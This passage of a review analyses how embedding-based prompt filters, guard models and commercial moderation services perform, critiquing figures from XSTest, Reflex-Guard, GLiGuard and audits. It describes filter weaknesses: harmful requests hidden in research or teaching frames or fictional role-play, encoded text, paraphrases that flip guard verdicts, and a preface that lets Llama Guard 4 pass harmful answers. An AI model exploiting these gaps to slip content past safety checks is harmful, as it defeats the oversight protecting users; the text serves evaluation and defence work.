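The prompts came from XSTest, a dataset for testing whether chatbots refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. It has 250 safe prompts, 25 for each of ten types, and unsafe counterparts for 200 of them. Kim and colleagues wrote counterparts for the other 50.

Each pair's score is the corrected cosine similarity introduced earlier, $\cos_{\text{norm}} = (\cos - m)/(1 - m)$, where $m$ is the average cosine similarity of random pairs.

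To estimate $m$, they drew 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts from another public dataset, shuffled them, and compared each of the first 500 with each of the last 500. A corrected score of 0 means two prompts are no more alike than a random pair, and 1 means their vectors point in the same direction.

The correction can change which model looks better. On the history pairs, ST5-Base had a corrected average similarity of 0.668 and SBERT-all had 0.698. Undoing the correction gives raw similarities of 0.907 and 0.726, which would have made ST5-Base look far worse at telling the prompts apart.

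The corrected similarities, averaged over the eleven models, were:

| Type | Unsafe prompt asks about | Safe prompt asks about | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Why an invasion was right | Why the invasion happened | 0.637 |
| Context | Stealing a car | Stealing a car in a video game | 0.592 |
| Group | A prejudice about people | The same "prejudice" about olives | 0.531 |
| Definition | How to take part in terrorism | What terrorism is | 0.520 |
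| Privacy (fictional) | A date's medical history | Donald Duck's medical history | 0.503 |
| Target | Harming a person | Preparing a fish | 0.486 |
| Homonym | Killing a person | Killing a computer process | 0.419 |
| Privacy (public) | A cleaner's home address | The White House's address | 0.386 |
| Action | Barring divorced people from office | Why divorced people can't breathe underwater | 0.371 |
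| Figurative | Killing people at an airport | Killing time at an airport | 0.359 |

Embedding models can distinguish some non-literal wording from literal wording, as their low similarity scores for figurative language and homonyms show. The "killing time" and "killing people" questions differ by only one word, yet the models placed them further apart than any other type of pair.

In these pairs, however, the figurative prompt is harmless despite its violent-sounding verb, whereas a euphemism expresses a harmful meaning in mild words. A model that separates the airport questions helps a filter avoid false alarms. To learn whether it would also help the filter catch euphemisms, researchers would have to check whether the model places "They let fifty people go" nearer to "They dismissed fifty staff" than to "They let fifty people go home early". XSTest has no such comparison. The result gives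 some reason to expect that models can handle euphemisms as common as "killing time", but no reason to expect that they can handle coded words that few people outside a group have ever used.

The scores seem to depend more on whether the subject changes than on whether the wording is literal. Swapping "people" for "time" turns a question about violence into one about boredom. In the context pairs, the safe prompt keeps the car theft and adds a setting, so most of the subject stays the same. The history pairs keep the whole subject and change only the stance, meaning whether the user wants an explanation or an endorsement, and the usual training pairs contain few examples of that difference. The group pairs fit this explanation less well, because they averaged 0.531 even though olives are a very different subject from people. Kim and colleagues observe that changing the action moved the vectors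 further than changing the group.

A filter that stores the loaded question about the invasion may therefore flag a pupil's homework question as well.

Averages over the eleven models also obscure some large differences. On the context pairs, SBERT-all scored 0.653, while LLM2vec-Mistral, which is built from a 7-billion-parameter language model, scored 0.429. The video game evidently had more effect on the larger model's embeddings. But LLM2vec-Mistral scored 0.654 on the history pairs, slightly above the average of all the models, so it was not similarly sensitive to an endorsement.

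### The nearest safe prompt

XSTest covers ten chosen types, so Kim and colleagues also built a more general test from Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 prompts that a responsible chatbot should refuse. They had GPT-4 turn each one into five safe prompts by changing a small part of it. Of the five, the one most similar to the original served as an approximation of the nearest safe prompt. Its corrected similarity to the original is the safety-boundary similarity:

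$$\max_{i=1,\dots,5} \cos_{\text{norm}}(p, p_i)$$

The average ranged from 0.571 for LLM2vec-Mistral to 0.732 for SimCSE trained on inference data. SimCSE trained without labelled pairs averaged 0.677, so pairs that improve a model's agreement with human similarity ratings did not help it separate safe from unsafe prompts. In the ST5 family, the average fell steadily as the models got larger, from 0.682 at 110 million parameters to 0.596 at almost 5 billion.

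These figures probably understate how close the nearest safe prompt is, because the highest similarity among five rewrites can't exceed the highest among all possible safe prompts. GPT-4 also interpreted "a small part" loosely. In the paper's example, it turned a question about causing pain into questions about relieving it and kept few of the original words, so a closer rewrite would have scored higher.

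Small differences between models mean little, because the correction accounts for the average similarity of random pairs but not for how widely their similarities vary. SBERT-all and ST5-Base both have a corrected boundary similarity of 0.682, but the raw similarities of random pairs have a standard deviation of 0.109 in SBERT-all and 0.043 in ST5-Base. The boundary similarity is 5.7 standard deviations above the random average in SBERT-all and 4.4 above it in ST5-Base.

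A low boundary similarity isn't enough for a good filter either, because a model could achieve it by spreading all texts far apart, including harmful paraphrases that the filter needs to recognise as alike. Kim and colleagues examine part of this problem in their second study.

### Which harms group together

The second study asks whether prompts with the same kind of harm lie near one another. Do-Not-Answer divides its prompts into twelve types of harm. For each prompt, the researchers found the ten most similar prompts in the rest of the dataset and counted how many were of the same type. Averaging that share over all the prompts of a type $C$ gives what they call categorical purity:

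$$\text{CP}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{p \in C} \frac{\text{number of the 10 nearest prompts to } p \text{ that are in } C}{10}$$

Requests for an individual's private information had the highest purity, followed by stereotypes. Disinformation had the lowest and hate speech the second lowest. Kim and colleagues suggest that the low-scoring types are too broad. The disinformation prompts, for example, include false health rumours, fake news about a business rival and spam comments. By contrast, requests for one colleague's email address and another's phone number have much in common even when worded differently.

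A filter that compares new text with stored examples may need only a modest collection to cover requests for private information well. It would need many more examples for hate speech, because the texts nearest to a new case often include little other hate speech.

Purity is also flawed because it depends on how many prompts a type contains. If neighbours were chosen at random from the other 938 prompts, a type with 150 prompts would have a purity of about 16% and a type with 40 would have about 4%. Part of the ranking could therefore reflect the size of the types. The dataset also contains only unsafe prompts. High purity for privacy shows that requests for private data lie close together, but a harmless request for a company's public phone number may lie among them.

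The ranking of models changed between the two studies. SimCSE trained on natural language inference data did better on purity than SimCSE trained without labels, but worse on the boundary. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had a lower average purity than the much older and smaller ST5-Base, despite a better boundary score. The largest ST5 model had the highest average purity and the second-lowest boundary similarity, so the two abilities need not conflict. An operator can't infer either ability from a general ranking of embedding models.

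All the prompts were short, simple and in English, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Longer prompts with several sentences could behave differently.

### Close vectors that a classifier can separate

Similarity scores are better evidence about filters that use similarity than about trained classifiers, which can use a direction that hardly affects the cosine. Kadadekar (2026) measured this difference on chatbot answers in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*. He embedded answers from three safety datasets with four models, then compared the average vectors of the safe and unsafe answers. The cosine between the averages was at least 0.825 and reached 0.999.

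In one dataset, each safe answer was paired with an unsafe answer to the same prompt, so topic alone could not distinguish them. The average safe and average unsafe vectors from the 3-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5 had a cosine similarity of 0.999. Ranking answers by their similarity to the safe average gave an AUC of 0.481, slightly worse than guessing. Logistic regression on the same vectors gave an AUC of 0.843.

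Similarity to the average safe answer can even rank unsafe answers above safe ones. Suppose the average safe vector is $(0.6, 0)$ and the average unsafe vector is $(0.7, 0.2)$, with a cosine of 0.96 between them. An answer's similarity to the safe average is then its first number, which averages 0.6 for safe answers and 0.7 for unsafe ones. A filter that passes answers resembling the safe average would favour the unsafe ones. The second number still distinguishes the two groups, and a trained classifier can learn to use it. Kadadekar found this kind of reversal on a dataset labelled by a jury of language models, where similarity to the safe average gave AUCs of only 0.358 to 0.405.

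Across all the datasets and models, however, logistic regression's AUC ranged from 0.632 to 0.857, and the lower end is too weak for most filters. Some of the signal may also come from style, since a classifier that used only twelve surface features, such as length and punctuation, reached an AUC of 0.640 on the paired answers. Answers also differ from requests, because an unsafe answer often contains the harmful content itself, while a veiled request only alludes to it.

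A nearest-example filter would probably perform poorly on the history pairs in Safe-Embed, but a trained classifier might still separate them.

### Seven datasets of implied meaning

In their 2026 position paper, Sun and colleagues ran a pilot study of fourteen embedding models on seven datasets, which cover their three levels of implied meaning. Most tasks followed the protocol of MTEB, a widely used benchmark for embedding models, in which a simple classifier is trained on frozen vectors. Some tasks involved no training and took the option whose vector was most similar to the question's as the model's answer.

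They also tested two baselines. One guessed labels at random, in proportion to how often each occurred. The other, called bag-of-tokens, represented a text only by its word pieces, not their order, so it cannot tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". An embedding model's gain over bag-of-tokens therefore shows roughly how much the model captures beyond vocabulary.

The table gives accuracy in percent. S-BERT here is all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

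| What the dataset tests | Random | Bag-of-tokens | S-BERT | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature (what an utterance suggests) | 48.5 | 56.5 | 61.7 | 80.3 |
| Presupposition (what it takes for granted) | 54.1 | 75.3 | 72.8 | 87.7 |
| Reference (what "here" or a stand-in name refers to) | 38.8 | 48.2 | 55.7 | 70.4 |
| Stance towards a politician | 51.3 | 73.4 | 72.9 | 83.7 |
| Implicit hate speech | 27.5 | 59.6 | 60.8 | 67.1 |
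| Social bias | 59.2 | 80.7 | 81.8 | 85.4 |
| Political leaning of news articles | 34.5 | 41.6 | 47.9 | 71.5 |
| Average of the seven | 44.8 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 75.2 |

S-BERT scored only 2.6 points higher than bag-of-tokens on average, and it scored lower on presupposition and stance. GTE-Qwen had the highest average, 75.2%, and has 7.6 billion parameters, more than 300 times as many as S-BERT.

The gains over bag-of-tokens were smallest on the two datasets closest to content moderation. The best model gained 23.8 points on implicature, but 7.5 on implicit hate speech and 4.7 on social bias. One explanation is that the models miss much of the implied hostility. Another is that vocabulary alone already predicts many of the labels in these datasets, which leaves less room for improvement. Both may be true, and the average scores can't separate the two effects.

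The implicit hate score also combines three tasks: detecting hateful posts, sorting them into kinds, and identifying the target. Filtering mainly requires the first. On detection alone, bag-of-tokens, which just counts word pieces, scored 74.5%, slightly above S-BERT's 73.2%. The best model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, scored 80.2%.

The implicature score combines ten tasks, and the best models' results on them range from near-perfect to poor. GTE-Qwen scored 100% on telling direct from indirect answers, and even bag-of-tokens scored 81.2%. No model scored above 56.0% on recovering what a speaker implied, where random guessing scored 24.9%.

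The models again did relatively well on figurative language. In one test they had to choose the right interpretation of a figurative expression, which is closer to recognising a euphemism than the airport questions were. Without a hint, Linq-Mistral, another 7-billion-parameter model, scored 88.6%, while S-BERT scored only 59.9% and bag-of-tokens 50.4%. Adding a contrastive hint to the question cut Linq-Mistral's score to 61.4%. Bag-of-tokens fell to 32.7%, well below the 49.7% for random guessing, which suggests that the hint shared words with the wrong interpretation. Even a strong model seems to misinterpret figurative expressions much more often when shared words favour another reading.

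On the sarcasm task, bag-of-tokens scored 12.5%, well below the 51.0% from random guessing. The task has only two labels, so a classifier that is wrong this often must have learned a pattern from the training texts that was reversed in the test texts. S-BERT scored 34.0%, apparently because it followed some of the same misleading wording, while E5-Mistral reached 69.0%. The sarcasm task also exaggerates the overall gain on implicature. Without it, the best model's lead over bag-of-tokens shrinks from 23.8 points to 20.3, and S-BERT's shrinks from 5.2 to 3.4.

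One presupposition task may barely have tested the models, since nine of the fourteen scored exactly 85.2% on it. Those nine probably gave the most common answer every time, in which case their accuracy is just the share of examples with that answer.

Sun and colleagues describe the overall pattern as uneven generalisation rather than complete failure. Different models led at different levels: Linq-Mistral on utterances, OpenAI's larger model on stance, hate and social bias, and E5-Mistral on political leaning. The collapse on figurative language after a contrastive hint fits their view that models rely on characteristic wording and do worse when the meaning depends on the situation or the speaker. Their own table shows gains of more than 20 points over word counting on implicature, reference and political leaning, so their broader claim that even the best embeddings gain only marginally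 is too strong. The claim does hold for the smaller models, which are the ones that make an embedding filter cheap to run.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy alone does not show how many harmful texts a filter misses. Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy on 1,000 posts, 400 of which contain implicit hate. Its recall could be anywhere from 50%, if all 200 errors are missed hate, to 100%, if all 200 are false alarms.

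In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) reported accuracy and recall on a corpus of posts from extremist accounts, 29% of them hateful. Jasper, an embedding model they had trained further on the corpus, had an accuracy of 85.0% and a recall of 73.6%. BERTweet, an older language model for tweets, had a lower accuracy of 79.5% but a higher recall of 81.8% after the same kind of training. In a sample of 1,000 posts with 293 hateful ones, Jasper would miss about 77 hateful posts and raise about 75 false alarms, while BERTweet would miss about 53 and raise about 155. Jasper is better on accuracy alone, but which model is better overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

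Accuracy also varies between datasets. Cheremetiev and colleagues trained a small classifier on the frozen vectors of NV-Embed, a 7-billion-parameter embedding model. The classifier was 83.8% accurate on new posts from the same corpus. Without retraining, it was 73.1% accurate on posts from a dataset of social biases and 67.1% accurate on DynaHate, for which annotators wrote posts meant to fool a classifier. Labelling every DynaHate post as hateful would have been 54% accurate.

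The embedding models in these studies all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores do not cover newer ones such as EmbeddingGemma. Larger models did better in both Safe-Embed and the seven-dataset pilot, which gives some reason to expect progress, at least among large models. But a newer network isn't automatically better at this. Cheremetiev and colleagues also averaged the token vectors of Qwen3-8B, a general language model from 2025, and trained the whole network on the extremist posts. It scored 80.3%, lower than the older NV-Embed scored with its vectors frozen.

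Another difference is that a chatbot filter screens requests rather than posts. A hateful post expresses contempt for a group, often in vocabulary that recurs across thousands of posts about immigration or race. A harmful request asks for help, and a veiled one may read like an ordinary question about chemistry, money or a neighbour. None of Sun and colleagues' seven datasets consists of such requests. The Safe-Embed prompts are requests, but nearly all of the unsafe ones state openly what the user wants.

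## How complete filters and commercial moderation services perform

A deployed filter adds a threshold and often some preprocessing to the vectors and small classifier, and it has to handle messages that its developers did not choose. The local prompt filter Reflex-Guard appears to do very well under these conditions. Ahmed and colleagues report that it catches 95.9% of harmful prompts with an embedding model of only 33 million parameters, and that it takes 37.6 milliseconds, compared with 255 milliseconds for Meta's guard model Llama Guard 2.

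### Reflex-Guard's headline figures

Reflex-Guard first searches a prompt for known disguises and decodes any encoded text. BGE-small then embeds the prompt as 384 numbers, and the filter blocks the prompt if the classifier's harm probability is 0.25 or more. Ahmed and colleagues compared seven classifiers: logistic regression, a vote among the five nearest examples, and five methods that combine many decision trees. The tree method HistGradientBoosting had the highest recall, and the nearest-example vote had the lowest, at 86.0%.

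The headline combines one classifier's recall with another's speed. HistGradientBoosting reached the 95.9% recall but took 44.7 milliseconds. LightGBM, another tree method, took 37.6 milliseconds and had a recall of 95.8%, so the mix-up hardly affects the recall claim. More importantly, both times cover only the embedding and classification steps. Complete runs with LightGBM averaged 54.9 milliseconds, and about one in a hundred took 285 milliseconds or longer. The 255-millisecond figure for Llama Guard 2 comes from earlier work on other hardware. The embedding filter is very probably faster, but the size of the difference is unclear from this comparison.

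Ahmed and colleagues also rank filters by a single score that combines recall and speed:

$$\text{RES} = \frac{\text{recall in percent}}{\log_2(\text{latency in ms} + 1)}$$

Logistic regression scores 16.79 and Llama Guard 2 scores 11.90. The score is a poor guide for anyone worried about missed harmful prompts, because a filter that missed 40% of them and answered in 10 milliseconds would score 17.3, higher than every system in the comparison.

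The researchers state only one false alarm rate, 5.4% for logistic regression. At that rate, a service that receives 100,000 harmless prompts a day would refuse 5,400 of them. The classifier's precision and recall imply a somewhat higher rate of 6.7%. If 509 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, the same share as in the researchers' whole collection, a recall of 94.7% means that the filter catches 482 of them. A precision of 93.6% means that it flags 515 prompts in all, so 33 of the 491 harmless prompts are false alarms.

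Ahmed and colleagues report a precision of 95.2% for HistGradientBoosting at a threshold of 0.25, but in their analysis of thresholds they report that none of 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. A threshold of 0.25 would then produce no false alarms, and precision would be 100%. Either the two results come from different sets of prompts or one of them is wrong.

The share of harmful prompts suggests that the sets were different. Ahmed and colleagues describe a separate test set of 4,568 prompts, of which 2,568 (56%) are harmful, all from sources that the classifiers never saw in training. But their reported accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about 51% of the prompts were harmful, as in the whole collection of 30,568. The 95.9% therefore probably comes from a random split of the whole collection, which is a much easier test.

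### What pooled data and random splits conceal

The collection has five sources, and all prompts from the same source have the same label. All 15,000 harmless prompts come from a set of general instructions. Most of the harmful prompts, 13,000, come from people who were trying to make a chatbot misbehave. A classifier can therefore do well by learning any trait that separates the sources, such as length, tone or format, even if the trait has nothing to do with harm.

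Language is the clearest example of a shortcut. The harmful prompts include 800 in Bengali, while the harmless ones come from an English instruction set, so a filter could classify all 800 correctly by flagging every Bengali message. The same shortcut would raise scores on the separate test set, where Bengali prompts make up 31% of the harmful prompts.

Near-copies cause another problem. Ahmed and colleagues turned 100 of the harmful prompts into 800 by translating them back and forth and replacing words with synonyms. If a random 80% of the prompts go into the training set, the chance that all seven other versions of a test prompt land in the test set with it is $0.2^7$, or about 1 in 78,000. Almost every such test prompt therefore has a reworded version in the training set. An operator needs to know how the filter handles a reworded request whose original is not in the training data, but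 the researchers list paraphrasing among the attacks they leave to future work.

Even a test without these flaws can hide a weakness if it reports only total recall. Suppose a test set has 2,000 harmful prompts, of which 1,900 are direct and 100 indirect. An imaginary filter catches 99% of the direct prompts and 37% of the indirect ones:

| | Prompts | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1,900 | 1,881 | 19 |
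| Indirect | 100 | 37 | 63 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,918 | 82 |

The filter misses most indirect prompts, but its total recall is still 95.9%, the same as Reflex-Guard's, because indirect prompts make up only 5% of the harmful prompts. They account for 77% of the misses. Total recall would still be 94% if the filter caught no indirect prompts. If users learned to be less direct and the share of indirect prompts rose to 30%, the filter's recall would fall to 80.4%.

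### Harmful requests in a harmless frame

Ahmed and colleagues separately tested Reflex-Guard on 60 prompts that place a harmful request inside a harmless-looking frame, such as a research or teaching scenario. At the default threshold, the filter caught none of them. It caught all 60 harmful requests with meaningless characters added. It also caught all 100 encoded prompts, but only 7% when the preprocessor didn't decode them first.

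According to the researchers, the harmless frame weakens the harmful signal and moves the vector to a region between the harmful and harmless prompts. They inferred this from the classifier's scores and did not report distances between vectors. The scores fit this explanation when converted to logits, as in the earlier calculation of how far a classifier can separate close neighbours. Harmless prompts had an average probability of 0.0021, framed prompts 0.05, and prompts with added characters 0.79. The corresponding logits are −6.2, −2.9 and 1.3, which puts the framed prompts a little less than halfway from harmless to harmful.

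If that is right, the vectors still contain some sign of harm and the threshold is too high. Ahmed and colleagues report that lowering it to 0.03 caught all 60 framed prompts without flagging any of the 2,000 harmless ones, but they do not report how many of the harmless prompts had a similar frame. The classifier may have reacted to the frame and not to the request inside it, in which case a genuine question from a researcher or teacher could get the same score. They also report that most framed prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which conflicts with their result because a threshold of 0.03 would miss those prompts.

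They propose using the lower threshold only when the preprocessor finds phrases typical of such frames. This would spare ordinary prompts, but the filter would then depend on a list of phrases, which a small change of wording can defeat. It would also be stricter with people who really do research or teach. A filter that also reads the chatbot's answer could avoid some of these problems.

### A lower score on a related task

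An older study of the same basic design got much weaker results. In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) tried to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a developer's instructions to a language model. Such text doesn't have to ask for anything harmful, so the results apply only loosely to harm filters. Ayub and Majumdar collected 467,057 different prompts, 24% of them malicious, and embedded them with three models. They trained three kinds of classifier on a random 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest.

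The best combination, with an AUC of 0.764, was a random forest on vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. A random forest classifies by a vote of many decision trees. On vectors from the small all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the random forest reached 0.730 and logistic regression only 0.608. Logistic regression draws a flat boundary through the embedding space, which evidently separated these prompts badly. On Reflex-Guard's data, however, logistic regression did almost as well as the best tree methods, with an AUC of 0.984 against 0.990.

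Ayub and Majumdar also report a precision and a recall of about 87%. These figures are consistent with the AUC of 0.764 if the precision and recall are averages over both classes, weighted by size, and if they computed the AUC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of graded scores. In that case, the filter caught about 56% of the malicious prompts and flagged 3.6% of the harmless ones. The precision and recall cannot describe the malicious prompts alone, because the false alarm rate would then be 4.1%, and a classifier that catches 87% at that rate must have an AUC of at least $0.87 \times 0.959 = 0.83$, above the reported 0.764.

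The sources of the prompts may explain part of the gap between the two studies. One dataset supplied 97% of Ayub and Majumdar's prompts before they removed duplicates. It must contain both labels, because the other five datasets together are too small to supply either class. A classifier could therefore infer little about a prompt's label from its source, whereas in Reflex-Guard's collection the source was enough to identify the label every time. The tasks also differ, so the comparison can't isolate this effect. In addition, an AUC computed from verdicts would usually understate how well the classifier ranks prompts.

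### Misses that remain after full training

GLiGuard, a small guard model from May 2026, reads a text together with the names of the possible labels. Its developers trained the whole network, which has about 300 million parameters, on labelled prompts and answers. It is therefore not an embedding-based harm classifier in the sense used here, which would be trained on vectors from a frozen general-purpose embedding model. Its errors can show what a filter still misses when it does not rely on frozen embeddings.

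GLiGuard had an average F1 of 87.7 on five sets of prompts, close to the 89.4 of the best guard model in the comparison, which has 7 billion parameters. It took 26 milliseconds to process a short text on a fast graphics card, while a guard model with 8 billion parameters took 426. Embedding filters therefore have a smaller speed advantage over guard models than the comparison with Llama Guard 2 suggests.

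The developers read a selection of the errors by hand but give no counts, so the examples show what kinds of misses occur, not how common they are. Several missed prompts placed a harmful request inside a long fictional story or a role for the chatbot to play. Others were indirect, such as a question about how to "take out more cars" that contained no explicit word for harm. Some asked for persuasive misinformation as if it were an ordinary writing task, and some were harmful only in the context of earlier messages, which GLiGuard did not receive.

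*GLiGuard* suggests that the length and sophistication of the stories dilute the harmful signal. Averaging can cause similar dilution in a sentence embedding, but instead of averaging token vectors, GLiGuard takes each verdict from the vector of a label token, which draws on the whole text through attention. If dilution is the right explanation, changing the pooling rule alone would not fix it in an embedding filter. Hand inspection can't establish the cause. Experiments that reword a text and check whether its label flips give better evidence, and guard models do not always pass them.

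GLiGuard's false alarms are the opposite error. It classified a question about whether to "charge people for a newsletter" as non-violent crime, and a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate. Single words seem to have too much influence in both missed harms and false alarms.

Some of the apparent errors come from the labels. One test set labels a question about how to "wipe out the competition" as unsafe, while another test prompt that asks for a hit man is labeled safe. The fragment "Yes, that is the one" is labeled unsafe because of the conversation it came from. Such labels make recall figures harder to interpret. If one in twenty prompts labeled harmful is really harmless, a perfect filter has a recall of 95%, and a filter can reach 95.9% only by flagging some harmless text.

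The Bengali prompts in Reflex-Guard's test have this problem. They come from MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.2 rate how adversarial each prompt was. It rated 45 of the 315, or 14%, as benign or mostly harmless.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ambiguous wording explains why chatbots refuse a harmful prompt in one language but answer it in another. Across 61 model configurations, they estimated how much harder each prompt was in each language than the model, the language and the prompt's difficulty in English would predict. This difference did not correlate significantly with ambiguity, so the study does not link misses to ambiguous wording.

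The result does not rule out ambiguity as a general cause of misses. If a prompt is equally ambiguous in every language, the statistical model includes the effect in the prompt's general difficulty and excludes it from the gap. The study also measured chatbot refusals, not filter verdicts. It did find that translation sometimes lost implied meaning. Among 30 well-translated prompts with unusually large gaps, native speakers judged that five had shifted in framing, for example by sounding less threatening or less specific.

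### Commercial moderation services

Many websites send each post to a company's moderation service instead of building their own filter. The service returns scores for categories such as hate or violence, and the website decides what action each score triggers. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five such services between March and August 2024 with about five million queries, using four English datasets in which about half the texts were hateful.

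Three of the datasets show how the services handle explicit and implicit hate. Civil Comments consists of long, mostly explicit comments. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains real posts with stereotypes and implicit hate, and ToxiGen contains partly machine-written implicit hate. The table gives the share of hateful texts each service missed and, for ToxiGen, the false alarm rate and AUC.

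| Service | Missed, Civil Comments | Missed, SBIC | Missed, ToxiGen | False alarms, ToxiGen | AUC, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 25.1% | 51.9% | 7.2% | 0.792 |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 22.4% | 35.5% | 39.1% | 0.650 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6% | 53.4% | about 54% | 5.6% | 0.872 |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28.1% | 42.0% | 63.9% | 16.4% | 0.670 |
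| Perspective (Google's Jigsaw unit) | 20.9% | 55.0% | 75.4% | 1.2% | 0.829 |

Hartmann and colleagues report a miss rate of 33.2% for OpenAI on ToxiGen, but this doesn't fit their other figures. In a balanced dataset, an accuracy of 70.3% means the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to 59.4%. With 5.6% false alarms, the miss rate must be about 54%.

Every service missed a larger share of the implicit hate than of the explicit hate in Civil Comments. Google had low miss rates, but it also flagged 39% of the harmless ToxiGen texts and 58% of the harmless ones in Civil Comments. The datasets differ in length as well as implicitness, and the longer texts in Civil Comments seem to make the task easier. On HateXplain, a dataset of short explicit posts, the services missed between 4% and 21% of the hateful posts but wrongly flagged more than 40% of the harmless ones.

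Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts despite an AUC of 0.829. If the scores of hateful and harmless texts followed bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold until it flagged 10% of harmless texts would raise the share of hateful texts caught from 25% to about 52%, so about half of the implicit hate would still get through.

Perspective's high scores also come from easy test data. Jigsaw reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on texts that it held back from training. Hartmann and colleagues measured 0.972 on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but only 0.702 on HateXplain and 0.739 on SBIC.

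To find the cause of the errors, the researchers masked words in misclassified texts and recorded how the scores changed. Names of groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim", made harmless sentences more likely to be classified as hate. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. Positive words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" made hateful sentences more likely to pass. Implicit hate often contains no slur and names no group directly, so it lacks the words that most affect these services' scores.

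Two of the researchers also sorted 1,086 missed texts from ToxiGen and HateXplain by likely cause. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the codes they assigned, depending on the service. Unusual names for the target group accounted for another 8% to 15%, positive words for 4% to 9%, and misspellings for at most 3%. The sorting is rough, because the two coders agreed only moderately well and were unsure about more than a tenth of the cases. In a further 7% to 12%, they thought the text was not hateful and the dataset's label was wrong.

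An earlier test of Perspective, in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), filled the same gap in ready-made template sentences with a slur, an ordinary name for a group, or a dogwhistle, a coded word whose hostile meaning only some listeners recognise. This produced 7,665 sentences, and because the templates stayed the same, differences in score depended on the inserted term. Scores varied widely even among slurs. The paper suggests that some slurs scored low because Perspective, as with dogwhistles, does not link them to the people they refer to.

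According to the same paper, Jigsaw built Perspective by training multilingual BERT-based models on annotated comments from online forums, then using them to train a smaller, faster network for each language. These networks learned from toxicity labels, so Perspective is not a general-purpose embedding with a classifier on top. Hartmann and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI don't document important details of their models and updates. The audit is therefore evidence about moderation services in general, and can't show whether a frozen embedding would do better or worse on the same posts.

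The audit's error rates also describe the services as they were in 2024. Hartmann and colleagues got consistent results when they repeated the accuracy tests about three months later, but they warn that the results may change when providers alter their systems. A website that uses one of these services would have to run its own test, counting implicit examples separately, to know what the current version misses.

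## What happens when a text is reworded in controlled experiments

The commercial moderation services missed more implicit hate than explicit hate, but the texts also differed in length, topic and source, any of which could have caused some of the misses. A controlled experiment removes these differences by changing only the wording or only the meaning of a single text. The filter should classify the text the same way when only the wording changes, but differently when harmless content replaces harmful content in the same phrasing.

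### Same meaning, new wording

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested how six guard models respond to paraphrases. They used two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma, ranging from 1 to 9 billion parameters. A small language model, Qwen 1.5, answered prompts from ToxiGen, the dataset of implicit hate used in the moderation audit. The same model then reworded each answer, with instructions to keep its meaning and tone, and discarded any rewording it judged to have a different meaning.

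Each guard model scored the safety of every answer and paraphrase from 0 to 1, where a score below 0.5 counts as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos grouped the answers by their original score and counted an answer as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases got the opposite label.

| Guard model | Flipped, confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Flipped, ambiguous | Flipped, confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
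| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Rewording often changed a confident "unsafe" label to "safe" and almost never did the reverse. But the groups of answers confidently labeled unsafe were probably very small. Pinneri and Louizos do not give the group sizes, but the flip rates of 35.71% and 53.12% match 5 out of 14 and 17 out of 32, or multiples of these numbers. If the first group had 14 answers, the 95% confidence interval for its flip rate runs from about 16% to 61%, so ranking the models by flip rate means little.

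The counting rule also makes the rates look high. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of flipping the label, 65% of answers with ten paraphrases would count as flipped.

Part of the asymmetry may be regression to the mean. A flip rate of 0.06% requires a group of more than 1,500 answers, so confidently safe scores were probably far more common than confidently unsafe ones. When an answer gets a rare, extreme score, that score may be partly due to chance features of its wording. Paraphrasing removes those features, so the new scores tend to be closer to the average, which is safe. The verdict still depends on wording in that case, but some flips may correct false alarms. For example, the larger Llama Guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90, although neither sentence is harmful on its own.

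Pinneri and Louizos also wrote some paraphrases by hand, including about twenty ways of declining to answer. The larger Llama Guard gave each of these refusals an average score above 0.95. Differences between wordings were usually small, but with certain prompts a refusal scored up to 0.99 lower than the standard wording, enough to reverse a confident verdict.

A stricter way to hold the content fixed is to change only the text around the answer. *Style Over Substance* (2026) did this with 600 chatbot answers and eight automatic safety judges. Most judges changed their verdicts little more often than they did on repeated runs of the same text. Llama Guard 4 was an exception, passing 12.3% of the harmful answers when one harmless-looking preface was added. The same preface had no effect on another guard model.

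In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) found even smaller effects of rewording. They tested 19 guards that judge whether an AI agent's next action is safe, given the user's request and what the agent has done so far. They reworded the request in six ways, one of them by hand, and left everything else unchanged. As a placebo, they made trivial changes to the spacing. Rewording changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the placebo did. For one guard built specifically for agents, the difference was 3.5 points.

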